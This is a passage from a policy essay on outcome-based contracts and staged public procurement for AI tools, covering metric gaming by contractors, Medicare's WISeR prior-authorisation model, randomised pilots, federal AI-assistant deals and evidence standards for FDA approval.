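If the benefit of each task is $100 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first hours do the most good, the flat fee produces 100 × (√3 + √3), or about $346 of benefit a week. Payment for readings produces 100 × √10, or about $316, so patients are worse off even though the vendor works 67% more hours. If the buyer could measure both tasks and pay for them equally, the vendor would split the 10 hours evenly and produce about $447.

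Which payment method works better depends on how much the unmeasured task matters. If each hour spent watching for falls does only half as much good, the flat fee produces about $274 and payment for readings does better. In this example, the two methods do equally well when the unmeasured task is about 82% as valuable as the measured one. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a buyer may do best with weak incentives, or none, when important work is hard to measure. The buyer can also give the two tasks to different people, so that the incentive for one can't draw effort away from the other.

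From 2004 the NHS paid British family doctors for meeting clinical targets, such as controlling patients' blood pressure. Doran and colleagues (2011) followed 148 practices and found that care improved faster at first on the measures that earned money. By 2006–07, care on the unpaid measures was worse than earlier trends predicted. The shortfall was small, but it is some evidence that paying for certain measures can draw effort away from others.

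Buyers can look for neglect of unpaid outcomes by tracking a few of them. For example, if a contract pays for better blood pressure control and falls rise while blood pressure improves, the contract is probably drawing attention away from something that matters.

### Changing the data

Measured results can improve because of how people record data. From 2012, Medicare penalised hospitals whose patients returned too often within 30 days, after adjusting for how ill those patients were. Readmission rates fell, but around the same time, new billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. This made the same patients look sicker and the hospitals' adjusted results look better. Most of these hospitals could have benefited from the change without doing anything dishonest. Ody and colleagues (2019) found that allowing for it removed nearly half of the apparent improvement.

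Some cases are fraud. In 2015 an English court jailed six former employees of A4e, a welfare-to-work company, who had forged files to claim payments for helping people into jobs under an earlier scheme.

A badly designed formula can have the same effect. The Work Programme judged contractors by the number of job outcomes in a year divided by the number of new clients that year. If a contractor placed 300 people in jobs in each of two years while its new clients fell from 1,000 to 600, its score would rise from 30% to 50% with no improvement in its work. The National Audit Office estimated that, because of this sort of flaw, contractors would receive about £31 million in bonuses in 2014–15, when an accurate measure would have justified about £6 million.

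One warning sign of gaming is a sudden improvement in a number the vendor reports, with no change in one it doesn't control. Another is a cluster of results just past the payment threshold. If payment requires a 15-point drop in blood pressure, and many patients drop by 15 or 16 points but very few by 13 or 14, the buyer should check the device logs.

### Arguing over the results and paying to collect them

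In August 2025, PHTI surveyed 309 people who choose digital health products for American insurers, health care providers and employers. TechTarget's *Risk-based contracts popular for digital health purchasing* reports that nearly half used contracts that tie payment to performance. The share was 75% among insurers, 61% among providers and 14% among employers. About a third of those who used these contracts put more than half of the contract's value at risk.

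Of the buyers surveyed, 62% wanted to change the thresholds that trigger payment, 57% wanted an alternative to clawbacks, and 42% wanted to change the rules on whose results count. Even so, 84% of providers and 76% of insurers without an outcome-based contract wanted one. Only 53% of employers did, and they worried about the administrative work. PHTI's 2026 survey found that most employers now tie payment to outcomes, so either these contracts are spreading fast or the two surveys measured different things.

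These contracts are also usually too short to measure most of the outcomes that matter in chronic illness. TechTarget reports that 73% of buyers sign for two years or less, so they either accept a surrogate outcome or leave before the result is known.

Disputes over what caused an outcome arise because each side can choose a comparison that suits it. In the multiple sclerosis scheme, the companies could blame the Canadian data, with some justification. A contract is at risk of such disputes if it specifies the target but not the comparison group, or if it names no one to settle disagreements.

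Administrative cost is easier to predict. Suppose a health app costs $200 per patient, half of the fee is at risk, and 40% of patients miss the target. The buyer recovers $40 per patient on average. If a nurse at $60 an hour needs 40 minutes to collect each patient's data and check the claim, the buyer gains nothing. With Velcade, the same work could recover £12,000. Outcome-based contracts therefore suit expensive products, or cheap ones whose results are already in a database. Barr argues that weak systems for collecting and reporting data are a significant reason earlier American payment schemes of this kind had mixed results.

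### WISeR, where the result is money saved

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) pays companies for a result that may not benefit patients. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run for six years. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain procedures must first ask a technology company, which uses AI to review the request. These procedures include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

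CMS does not pay the companies for reviewing requests. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, a company earns money when it refuses one and the refusal stands:

payment = usual Medicare spending × (1 − 2025 denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The denial rate is the share of claims for that procedure that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary before WISeR began, so the formula roughly adjusts for claims that would have been denied anyway. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies with good scores, 95% for those with middling scores and 90% for those with the worst scores.

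Suppose Medicare usually spends $1,000 on a procedure and refused 8% of claims for it in 2025. A refusal earns the company $230, or $207 if the company's quality is poor, and an approval earns it nothing. The payment for a refusal is the same whether the procedure was useless or the patient needed it, and CMS doesn't subtract the cost of other care that the patient may need later.

The company also earns nothing when doctors stop requesting useless procedures, although that would be the best result for Medicare. It loses future income whenever a doctor becomes exempt from review. Doctors can qualify for an exemption if at least 90% of ten or more requests are approved, but the company decides which requests to approve.

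#### What CMS says in its defence

CMS has a reasonable case for trying something. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes grew from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), and investigators have found fraud in that market. Some procedures on the list do little good. Trials have found arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis no better than a sham operation, so a patient whose request is refused avoids the risks of surgery without giving up any benefit.

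CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* also describes several safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. CMS audits decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. A company loses its payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal.

These protections have gaps. A doctor who wants to appeal must first provide the procedure without a guarantee of payment, then wait for Medicare to refuse the claim, and few may do so. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, more than 75% of appealed denials are overturned, but 82% of people do not appeal, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). If the same rates applied to WISeR and no one resubmitted, appeals would reverse only about 14% of wrongful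 refusals, and each wrongful refusal would still earn the company about $199 on average.

The quality penalty is small too. A company with 5,000 proper refusals at $230 each would earn $1.15 million. The lowest quality score would cut that by 10%, but about 640 wrongful refusals at $199 each would make up the loss. Many doctors do resubmit, which reduces this gain. Expulsion is also a much stronger threat than the 10% cut.

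#### The first year

Early results concern refusals and delays more than health. In Texas, the companies' system approved about 62% of requests at first, and physician review raised the rate to 84%, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first check, which suggests their review matters. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, but they cover a different mix of procedures.

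The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to reply within three days. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS before the launch that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

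Hanson reported in November, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, that CMS had sent warnings to four of the six companies by March. New Jersey's company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no letters at all. Both companies blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. Hospitals in Washington told their trade association that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to approve. Hanson notes that the warning letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed.

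Doctors have described what they believe are AI errors. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), an Arizona doctor recalls a refusal that discussed the patient's mid-back when the request was for a neck injection. The head of Oklahoma's company said he had heard of no such fabrications. KFF Health News also reports that CMS expects to pay for more appeals because of WISeR, and that this cost will reduce the savings.

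Measuring those savings will be difficult. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on WISeR procedures in 2024, and Medicare cut what it pays for them nationwide on the day the model began. CMS expects that cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. Comparing spending before and after January 2026 would credit the AI companies with most of that reduction, so CMS has to compare the six states with similar states outside the model.

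CMS plans to monitor hospital admissions, deaths and other harm among WISeR patients, according to Federal Budget IQ, but none of these affects the companies' pay. A better contract would pay a fixed fee for each review, adjusted for accuracy. An independent clinician would recheck a random sample of approvals and refusals, and the company would earn as much for a correct approval as for a correct refusal. Congress may end the model before any such change. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee has voted to cut off its funding, and the temporary law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

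### Remedies with evidence behind them

The Peterborough social impact bond in England avoided several of these problems. From 2010, private investors paid for help with housing, work and addiction for men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than a year. The government and a lottery fund would repay them only if reconvictions fell by at least 10% in one group of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5% across all groups.

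The contract counted every man who left after a short sentence, whether or not he accepted help, so the charities gained nothing by choosing the easiest clients. Reconvictions came from police records, which the charities couldn't alter. Independent researchers matched each man with up to ten similar men from other prisons. Reconvictions in the first group were 8.4% lower than in its comparison group, which was too small a difference to trigger payment. Across both groups they were 9% lower, and the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. Matching gives weaker evidence than randomisation, and the scheme ended early when the government reorganised probation, but both sides accepted the result.

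Randomisation can be easy when a buyer has several suppliers. The Work Programme randomly assigned clients to the two or three contractors in each area, so officials could compare contractors fairly without adjusting for how hard their clients were to help. This comparison could show which contractor was better, but not whether the programme itself worked, because it included no one who went without it. A school district could randomly assign classrooms to one of two AI tutors or to ordinary lessons, and learn both which tutor works better and whether either improves on ordinary lessons.

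The best evidence on how to get honest data comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which the state assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The same arrangement would suit a contract for an AI tool, with the buyer and vendor both paying into a fund that hires whoever measures the outcome.

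Broad tests can limit the multitask problem. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied bonuses for teachers in rural schools in Andhra Pradesh, India, based on how much their pupils improved in maths and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Outsiders ran the tests, which included questions that pupils could not answer by rote. Better reading and arithmetic probably helped pupils in other subjects, which is a reason to pay for skills that support the unmeasured work rather than compete with it.

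## Buying AI through staged public procurement

Outcome-based contracts often went wrong because nobody had arranged a fair comparison before payments began. A public buyer can build that comparison into a tender, because it decides who gets the product, when and on what terms.

Suppose an English council has 24 teams deciding 24,000 benefit claims a year, and a claim takes 40 days on average. The council can spend £600,000 a year, or £25 per claim, on speeding up decisions. A staged tender would let it commit that money gradually. If it instead asked for "an AI assistant for caseworkers", scored some demonstrations and signed for three years, it would commit £1.8 million before knowing whether claimants would get decisions sooner.

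### Stating the outcome and asking for evidence

The tender should specify correct decisions in fewer days and let bidders choose the technology. Simple software that checks whether a form is complete can then compete with a language model and may win the contract.

The council needs to ask for both speed and accuracy, because a supplier can easily improve one at the expense of the other. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the US Social Security Administration aims to decide initial disability claims in 215 days and relies on automation to do so, but its performance plan contains almost no measures of the automated tools' accuracy.

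On the earlier valuation of life satisfaction, each day's wait does a claimant about £18 of harm, and a wrongful refusal that takes 90 days to correct does about £1,600. The council might therefore ask for decisions at least 3 days sooner, with at most one additional wrongful refusal per 100 claims. At those limits, the faster decisions are worth £53 per claim and the additional refusals do £16 of harm per claim, so the net benefit is £37 for a price of £25.

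Each bidder then submits its existing evidence in two or three pages. The council asks who ran the study, what the comparison was, which version they tested and what happened to the people served. It also asks for any unfavourable results, and the contract should let the council terminate if the bidder hid any. The council gives no marks for benchmark scores at this stage. A bidder without trial evidence can still enter, since the pilot will produce some.

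This is also the time to remove contract terms that forbid testing. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed an AI platform licence that would have barred it from any "test or review" of the system. The supplier dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations.

### Paying for a pilot

The council shortlists two suppliers. Following a published plan, it randomly assigns six teams to each supplier for three months, while the other 12 teams work as they do now. At £25 per claim, the 3,000 claims in the pilot cost £75,000. An independent evaluator might cost another £50,000.

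A trial in Colorado shows why officials should keep the comparison teams, which they will be tempted to drop under pressure. The state's labour department tested an AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of unemployment claims. *The Law of Evaluation* has three authors, two of whom helped to run the trial. Reviewers liked the tool, and results were better than in earlier periods. But Ho and colleagues report that it did not save time compared with the control group, although it may have made reviewers' decisions more consistent. Had officials relied on staff feedback and a comparison with earlier periods, they would have recommended buying the tool.

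Three months is too short to measure each supplier's saving precisely. If the time per claim has a standard deviation of 20 days, and claims in the same team are slightly alike (an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02), the measured saving for each supplier has a standard error of about 1.5 days. If the council required a measured saving of 3 days, it would have a 50% chance of rejecting a tool that truly saves 3 days. Requiring only 1 day would give that tool a 90% chance of passing, but would also give a tool that saves no time about a 25% chance. The council can accept the looser requirement because the rollout will test the tool again.

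The pilot contract needs these terms:

- The supplier logs every suggestion and the version that produced it, and the evaluator gets the logs in a usable format.
- The supplier gives notice before any change of model, including changes it considers improvements.
- The council can publish the results whatever they are.
- The supplier receives a fixed fee. A withhold would mostly punish bad luck in a study this small.
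- The price for the full rollout is already in the bid, because the council will have less bargaining power once its staff have got used to the tool.

### Randomising the rollout

If one supplier passes, 18 teams will still be without its tool. The council has to phase the rollout anyway, because its trainers can handle only about six teams at once. It can draw lots for the order and bring in six teams every three months, which costs almost nothing and produces a stepped-wedge trial. The contract should stop the supplier from choosing the order or giving early teams more support than later ones.

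The council makes its final decision after nine months, while six teams are still working the old way. The evaluator therefore has a comparison group until the end, and the council still knows how to manage without the tool.

| Result after nine months | What the council does |
|---|---|
| At least 3 days sooner, refusals within the limit | Extends to all teams for two years at £25 per claim |
| 1.5 to 3 days sooner, refusals within the limit | Extends for one year at £10 per claim |
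| Less than 1.5 days sooner | Leaves within 90 days |
| Refusals above the limit | Stops immediately, however fast the decisions are |

The lower price is fair because saving 1.5 days is worth about £27, or roughly £11 after allowing for the maximum number of additional refusals.

Ending the contract also costs money, so each bidder should price the exit in its tender. The supplier would have to export the council's data in an open format, keep the service running at the same price for the 90 days and then delete its copy of the data. Without these terms, the council might keep a failed tool because removing it looks expensive.

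### What American law requires and permits

Ho and colleagues argue that federal agencies don't need a new law to do this, because three sets of existing legal rules already require them to evaluate what they run and buy.

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results against them and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to publish the main questions they need to answer and a plan for the studies that will answer them. Procurement rules let agencies demand tests and performance standards from suppliers. The article proposes that every AI project get basic performance measures, that riskier ones also get continuous quality checks, and that high-stakes ones get a pilot or randomised trial.

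Officials can cite these laws to support a randomised pilot, but they can usually comply without running one. The Evidence Act leaves agencies to decide which programmes are significant enough to evaluate, and most have left AI out. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affected people's rights in 2024, but none of them appears in its 2025 evaluation plan. Agencies that do measure performance can still measure the wrong things. The customs agency reported beating its target on every measure for the system that selects travellers and cargo for inspection, but none of those measures covered false positives.

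The most specific rules are two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems under realistic conditions before deployment, assess their expected benefits and risks, have someone independent review that assessment, and monitor the systems afterwards. M-25-22, on purchasing, calls for surveillance plans with measurable outcomes and for contracts that allow regular independent evaluation. It also bans terms that stop an agency from sharing test results internally. Ho and colleagues want the budget office to clarify whether "internally" includes outside evaluators. This uncertainty is another reason to include a right to publish in the contract.

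Both memoranda still appeared to be in force in September 2026, when the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, cited them in announcing its new agreement with OpenAI. But they are executive guidance, so any administration can withdraw them.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long supported staged buying. The provisions that Ho and colleagues cite let an agency test a first example of a new product before committing to the rest, and direct it to buy information technology in modules where practicable. For services, they call for performance standards and a plan for checking that those standards are met. The government has been rewriting the FAR, and agencies are applying the new text through temporary departures called class deviations. The Commerce Department (2025), for example, adopted all the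 revised parts effective 15 January 2026. Officials should therefore check their agency's current text before citing a section number.

GSA has also written a standard contract clause for language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking still to come. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run its own automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so it should help where those terms ban testing.

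The clause is useful but too weak for a pilot in two respects. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate, but they don't have to report improvements, which would also disturb a trial. The clause also makes suppliers pay towards removing the system only if the government ends the contract because the supplier is at fault, and then only up to 25% of the order. If an agency ends a $400,000 order for that reason and removal costs $150,000, the supplier owes at most $100,000. If the agency leaves because the tool worked as described but helped nobody, it may have to pay the whole $150,000 unless its own contract covers that case.

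### What British law permits

The Procurement Act 2023 has governed most public purchasing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since February 2025. Scotland has its own rules. The Act suits staged tenders because its "competitive flexible procedure" lets buyers design their own stages, including a pilot, as long as they describe them in the tender notice. Buyers should specify performance or function rather than design where they can, and they may talk to suppliers before the tender opens.

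The Act also allows a buyer to award a contract without competition for a prototype or other novel product it wants to test. This is quicker, but buying the product at scale would normally require a separate competition. The council in the example would do better to run one competition covering both the pilot and the rollout. It should also write the break points and expected model updates into the contract, because the Act restricts changes to a signed contract unless the contract already provides for them.

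For contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer must normally publish at least three key performance indicators and report on them every year. The council's £1.8 million contract falls below that threshold, so it could choose whether to publish them. Even above the threshold, the Act doesn't require a comparison group.

### Federal AI assistants for a dollar

The US government began its largest purchase of AI assistants in a way that was almost the opposite of staged procurement. From August 2025, the General Services Administration's OneGov programme offered agencies the main commercial assistants for almost nothing. Under an existing contract, ChatGPT had cost $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

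| Assistant | Offer in 2025 | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, until 28 February 2027 |

Agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. The deals had some merit as a trial, since they let staff try products before their agencies committed to a long-term purchase. A director at NASA's procurement office said that OneGov had helped it to "prove value", but gave no figures.

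GSA does not appear to have used any evidence about benefit to decide on renewal. When it announced the new OpenAI deal, it cited $1.4 billion in savings and access for 3.5 million employees. That is $400 per employee, but a discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise have paid full price for the same thing. Access also doesn't guarantee use, and OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for IT products, said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) that GSA considers what makes sense for the government and "what may not have taken flight". That suggests popularity mattered. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's offer was extended when it ran out in November, and neither GSA nor Google commented.

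Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned that the real costs would come later. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that staff get used to an assistant even when nothing technical ties them to it, so the agency loses leverage before it negotiates the full price. The renewals partly support her argument. Prices are rising, but two of the three suppliers agreed to large discounts and no minimum spending, so agencies can still use less.

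Charging by usage still doesn't tie the price to benefit, and it makes costs hard to predict. An analyst quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

Agencies missed a chance to do research during the year when assistants were nearly free. An agency that could give everyone an assistant for a dollar could have randomly chosen which offices got it in October and which in April, then compared their backlogs and errors, at the same licence cost. Now that so many employees use the assistants, an agency would have to take them away from some staff to make the same comparison.

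### Paying tutors by results in American schools

American school districts have tried payment by results for teaching at least twice. In 1970–71, the federal Office of Economic Opportunity hired six companies to teach reading and maths to struggling pupils in 18 districts. A company earned nothing for a pupil who gained less than a full grade level in the year. Overall, the companies' pupils did no better than similar pupils in ordinary classes, and federal interest soon faded. In an earlier project in Texarkana, the contractor had put test questions into its lessons.

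The current version began after the pandemic, with Duval County in Florida and Ector County in Texas among the first districts to use it. The Southern Education Foundation, a non-profit that promotes these contracts, recommends making at least 40% of the price depend on pupils' results. The district, in turn, promises that pupils will attend a minimum number of sessions, and still pays the tutoring company if they don't. That term would be useful for AI tutors, which pupils in several trials barely used, because it gives the school a financial reason to schedule the sessions.

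The published results are mostly the share of pupils who reached their goal, which doesn't show what the tutoring added. Suppose a district pays $1,000 per pupil, with $400 of it dependent on reaching a growth target. If half the pupils reach it, the average payment is $800, including $200 in performance pay. If 35% would have reached it with ordinary lessons, $140 of that $200 paid for progress that would have happened anyway. A target set at the national median makes this worse, because about half of all pupils meet it by definition. A district with more eligible pupils than places could offer the places by lottery and pay for the difference in results between pupils who were offered a place and those who weren't.

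These contracts also need a plan in case the supplier goes out of business. FEV Tutor, an online tutoring company that Ector County had used, closed abruptly in January 2025, in the middle of the school year. A buyer of AI tutoring should keep its own copy of pupils' records and avoid paying far in advance.

### A promise to buy whatever meets the standard

A staged tender works only if a worthwhile product already exists. If none exists, a buyer can announce a standard and promise to pay for anything that meets it. Economists call this an advance market commitment.

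The best-known example concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries that could not pay much. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a scheme that began operating in 2009.

1. The World Health Organization published the minimum standard. A vaccine had to cover, for example, strains responsible for at least 60% of serious disease in the target region.
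2. Independent experts judged whether each vaccine met it.
3. A manufacturer promised to supply a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
4. In return, it received an additional $3.50 per dose on its early sales, up to a share of the fund that matched its share of the 200 million doses needed each year.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year would get 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This money would double the price of its first 64 million doses, about a fifth of its ten-year supply. Donors would have paid nothing if no vaccine had met the standard, and nothing for doses that no country wanted.

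GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer joined in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India joined ten years later with a cheaper vaccine. Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Not all of that is due to the commitment. The first two vaccines were already close to approval, so the money probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention, and critics thought the companies had been overpaid. Kremer and colleagues also found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. That is reasonable evidence, though it compares only two vaccines.

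A group of English schools could make a similar offer for a maths tutor, promising £60 per pupil for the first 100,000 pupils and £20 per pupil after that for any product that beats ordinary lessons by 0.1 standard deviations in an independent trial. At the earlier benchmark of £1,500 per standard deviation, that gain would be worth £150 per pupil. The higher initial price would cost the schools an extra £4 million, which they would pay only if a product passed.

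The comparison with vaccines has limits. Regulators could judge a new pneumococcal vaccine partly by the antibodies it produced, because earlier trials had linked antibodies to protection, but AI tutors have no equivalent surrogate measure. The promise would also have to require regular retesting, because a company could replace its tutor's model a month after the tutor passed.

### Small buyers, small suppliers and short-lived products

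Many public bodies lack the staff to run trials. Ho and colleagues found that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 employees, has fewer than five full-time evaluators. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences ran more than 120 evaluations for other agencies, but the office no longer exists. Small buyers can't easily fill the gap alone. If the council set aside 1% of its annual budget, it would have £6,000, which wouldn't pay for the evaluator in the example. Ten similar councils would have £60,000 between them, enough for one shared trial. They could run one tender with a common plan, and each could contribute a few teams. A parish or a single school should buy what a larger body has tested instead of running its own trial. This is another reason for buyers to insist on the right to publish trial results.

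A long process with many conditions can also favour large suppliers, which can afford to wait. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported a trade group's worry that parts of GSA's new clause could hamper companies that want to sell to the government. But small companies have also fared poorly under the simpler route. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*), more than a year after the first dollar deals. Ask Sage, a rival AI company, protested against those deals, arguing that a tiny price in the first year, with no clear price for later years, could reduce competition (Centre Law Group, *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*). A paid pilot gives a small company income and a result it can show to other buyers. The council can help further by limiting the paperwork, paying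 monthly and refusing all free pilots, which only large suppliers can afford to offer.

Products may change before the pilot ends, and some suppliers will release several models in nine months. As in any trial, the council can allow updates under rules set in advance and judge the service with its updates included. For example, each new version could go first to a few randomly chosen teams for two weeks. A supplier that replaces the whole product should go back to the pilot stage. The contract needs to define what counts as a replacement, for example a change in what the tool does without a caseworker's approval.

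## Making deployment approval depend on evidence of benefit

If a council buys a useless tool, it wastes its own money, and other councils can choose differently. A regulator's decision applies to every buyer, so withholding approval is the strongest way to reward benefit and also the one where a mistake does the most harm.

### Is it safe enough, and does it work?

An AI tool can easily be safe enough without helping patients. A chest X-ray tool, for example, is safe enough if radiologists who use it miss no more cancers than before and false alarms don't send too many healthy people for scans. It helps patients if they start treatment earlier or live longer.

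American drug law took 56 years to require evidence of both safety and effectiveness. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act mostly dealt with labels, and officials could act only after a product was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts the case of Clark Stanley, who sold a snake-oil liniment. Government chemists tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine. In 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required them to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies.

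Public pressure for the 1962 law came from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. But an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing safety rules. The law's effectiveness requirement came more from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices, where witnesses complained that patients were paying a lot for drugs that did little.

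The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of about 3,400 products (roughly 30%) ineffective. Requiring companies to submit safety evidence had not kept these drugs off the market, and doctors had prescribed them for years.

### AI devices that resemble older devices

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of September 2025 (Palmer, 2026, *Who will pay for AI in health care?*). Well over 90% of such devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the new device has the same purpose as one already on the market and is about as safe and effective. For software that reads scans, this usually means comparing its accuracy with the existing device's on stored images.

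Comparing each new product only with the one before it can let performance decline over time. Suppose the FDA accepts a new product if the share of cancers it finds is at most 2 percentage points lower than the previous product's. If the first product finds 90% of cancers, the fifth one after it could find only 80%, even though each one met the rule. Reviewers would probably notice a decline that steep, but the method still doesn't guarantee that the first product helped patients.

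Few makers do more than the route requires. Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that 126 of 130 AI devices had been tested only in retrospective studies, which use data that already exist. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Lin and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices. Only 53 summaries described a prospective study, 6 described a randomised trial and 3 reported any patient outcomes. Nearly half did not state the study design. Some makers may have run trials that the summaries omit, but a hospital can't learn of them from the summaries.

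The 510(k) route is defensible. A radiologist checks the output of most of these devices, which limits the damage from errors, and requiring a patient-outcome trial for each of the 1,357 products would be unreasonable. Regulators have long judged diagnostic tests mainly on accuracy. The route works tolerably well as long as someone else, usually an insurer, asks about benefit before paying.

Palmer reports that insurers pay for very few AI devices, so some sellers charge patients directly. RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, offers women an AI-based reading of their mammograms for $40. About half accept, which brings in roughly $30 million a year. These women have to decide whether to buy a product that most health economists would struggle to evaluate.

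### Approving drugs first and proving benefit later

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate outcome that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Accelerated approval resembles coverage with evidence development, except that the permission to sell is provisional rather than the payment.

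Approving drugs on indirect evidence of benefit worked very well for HIV. The FDA approved indinavir in 1996 after a 42-day review, mainly because the drug lowered the amount of virus in patients' blood. A trial published the following year found that 6% of patients who took indinavir with two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took only the older drugs. A slower process would have led to many deaths.

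Cancer drugs have a weaker record. Gyawali and colleagues (2019) found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of the 93 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval by 2017. Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up.

| Result after more than five years | Uses of cancer drugs (of 46) |
|---|---|
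| Confirmatory trial showed longer life or better quality of life | 20 (43%) |
| FDA gave regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| FDA approval withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Confirmatory trial still under way | 7 (15%) |

The FDA gave regular approval to more uses than had shown a benefit to patients, because it often accepted confirmatory trials that measured another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows. The other drugs may still help patients, since some trials were too small or too short to detect longer survival. But a patient who took one of these drugs had less than an even chance that a later trial would show it helped.

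Many companies were also slow to finish their confirmatory trials. In 2022 a federal inspector general found 104 drug applications with unfinished trials, and 35 of those trials were past their original completion date. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) report a similar problem in *An FDA for AI?* with studies that companies promised after ordinary approvals. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 of these commitments.

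Withdrawing approval could take years even after a product clearly fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the maker contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated drug approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. Starting the trial first is probably the most useful of these changes for AI, because a control group is harder to recruit once people are reluctant to work without the technology, as developers in METR's research already were.

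### The argument for requiring proof of benefit

The argument for refusing to approve an AI tool until its maker has shown that it helps people has five premises:

1. The people who rely on the tool can't tell whether it helps them.
2. Test scores can't tell them either.
3. A tool that doesn't help still does harm, because it costs money and time or takes the place of something better.
4. Companies won't run the necessary trials unless approval depends on them.
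5. Useless tools would do more harm than waiting for proof would.

The first three premises are plausible for a tool that advises clinicians or screens for cancer, but much weaker for one that drafts emails, because the user can see whether the email is any good.

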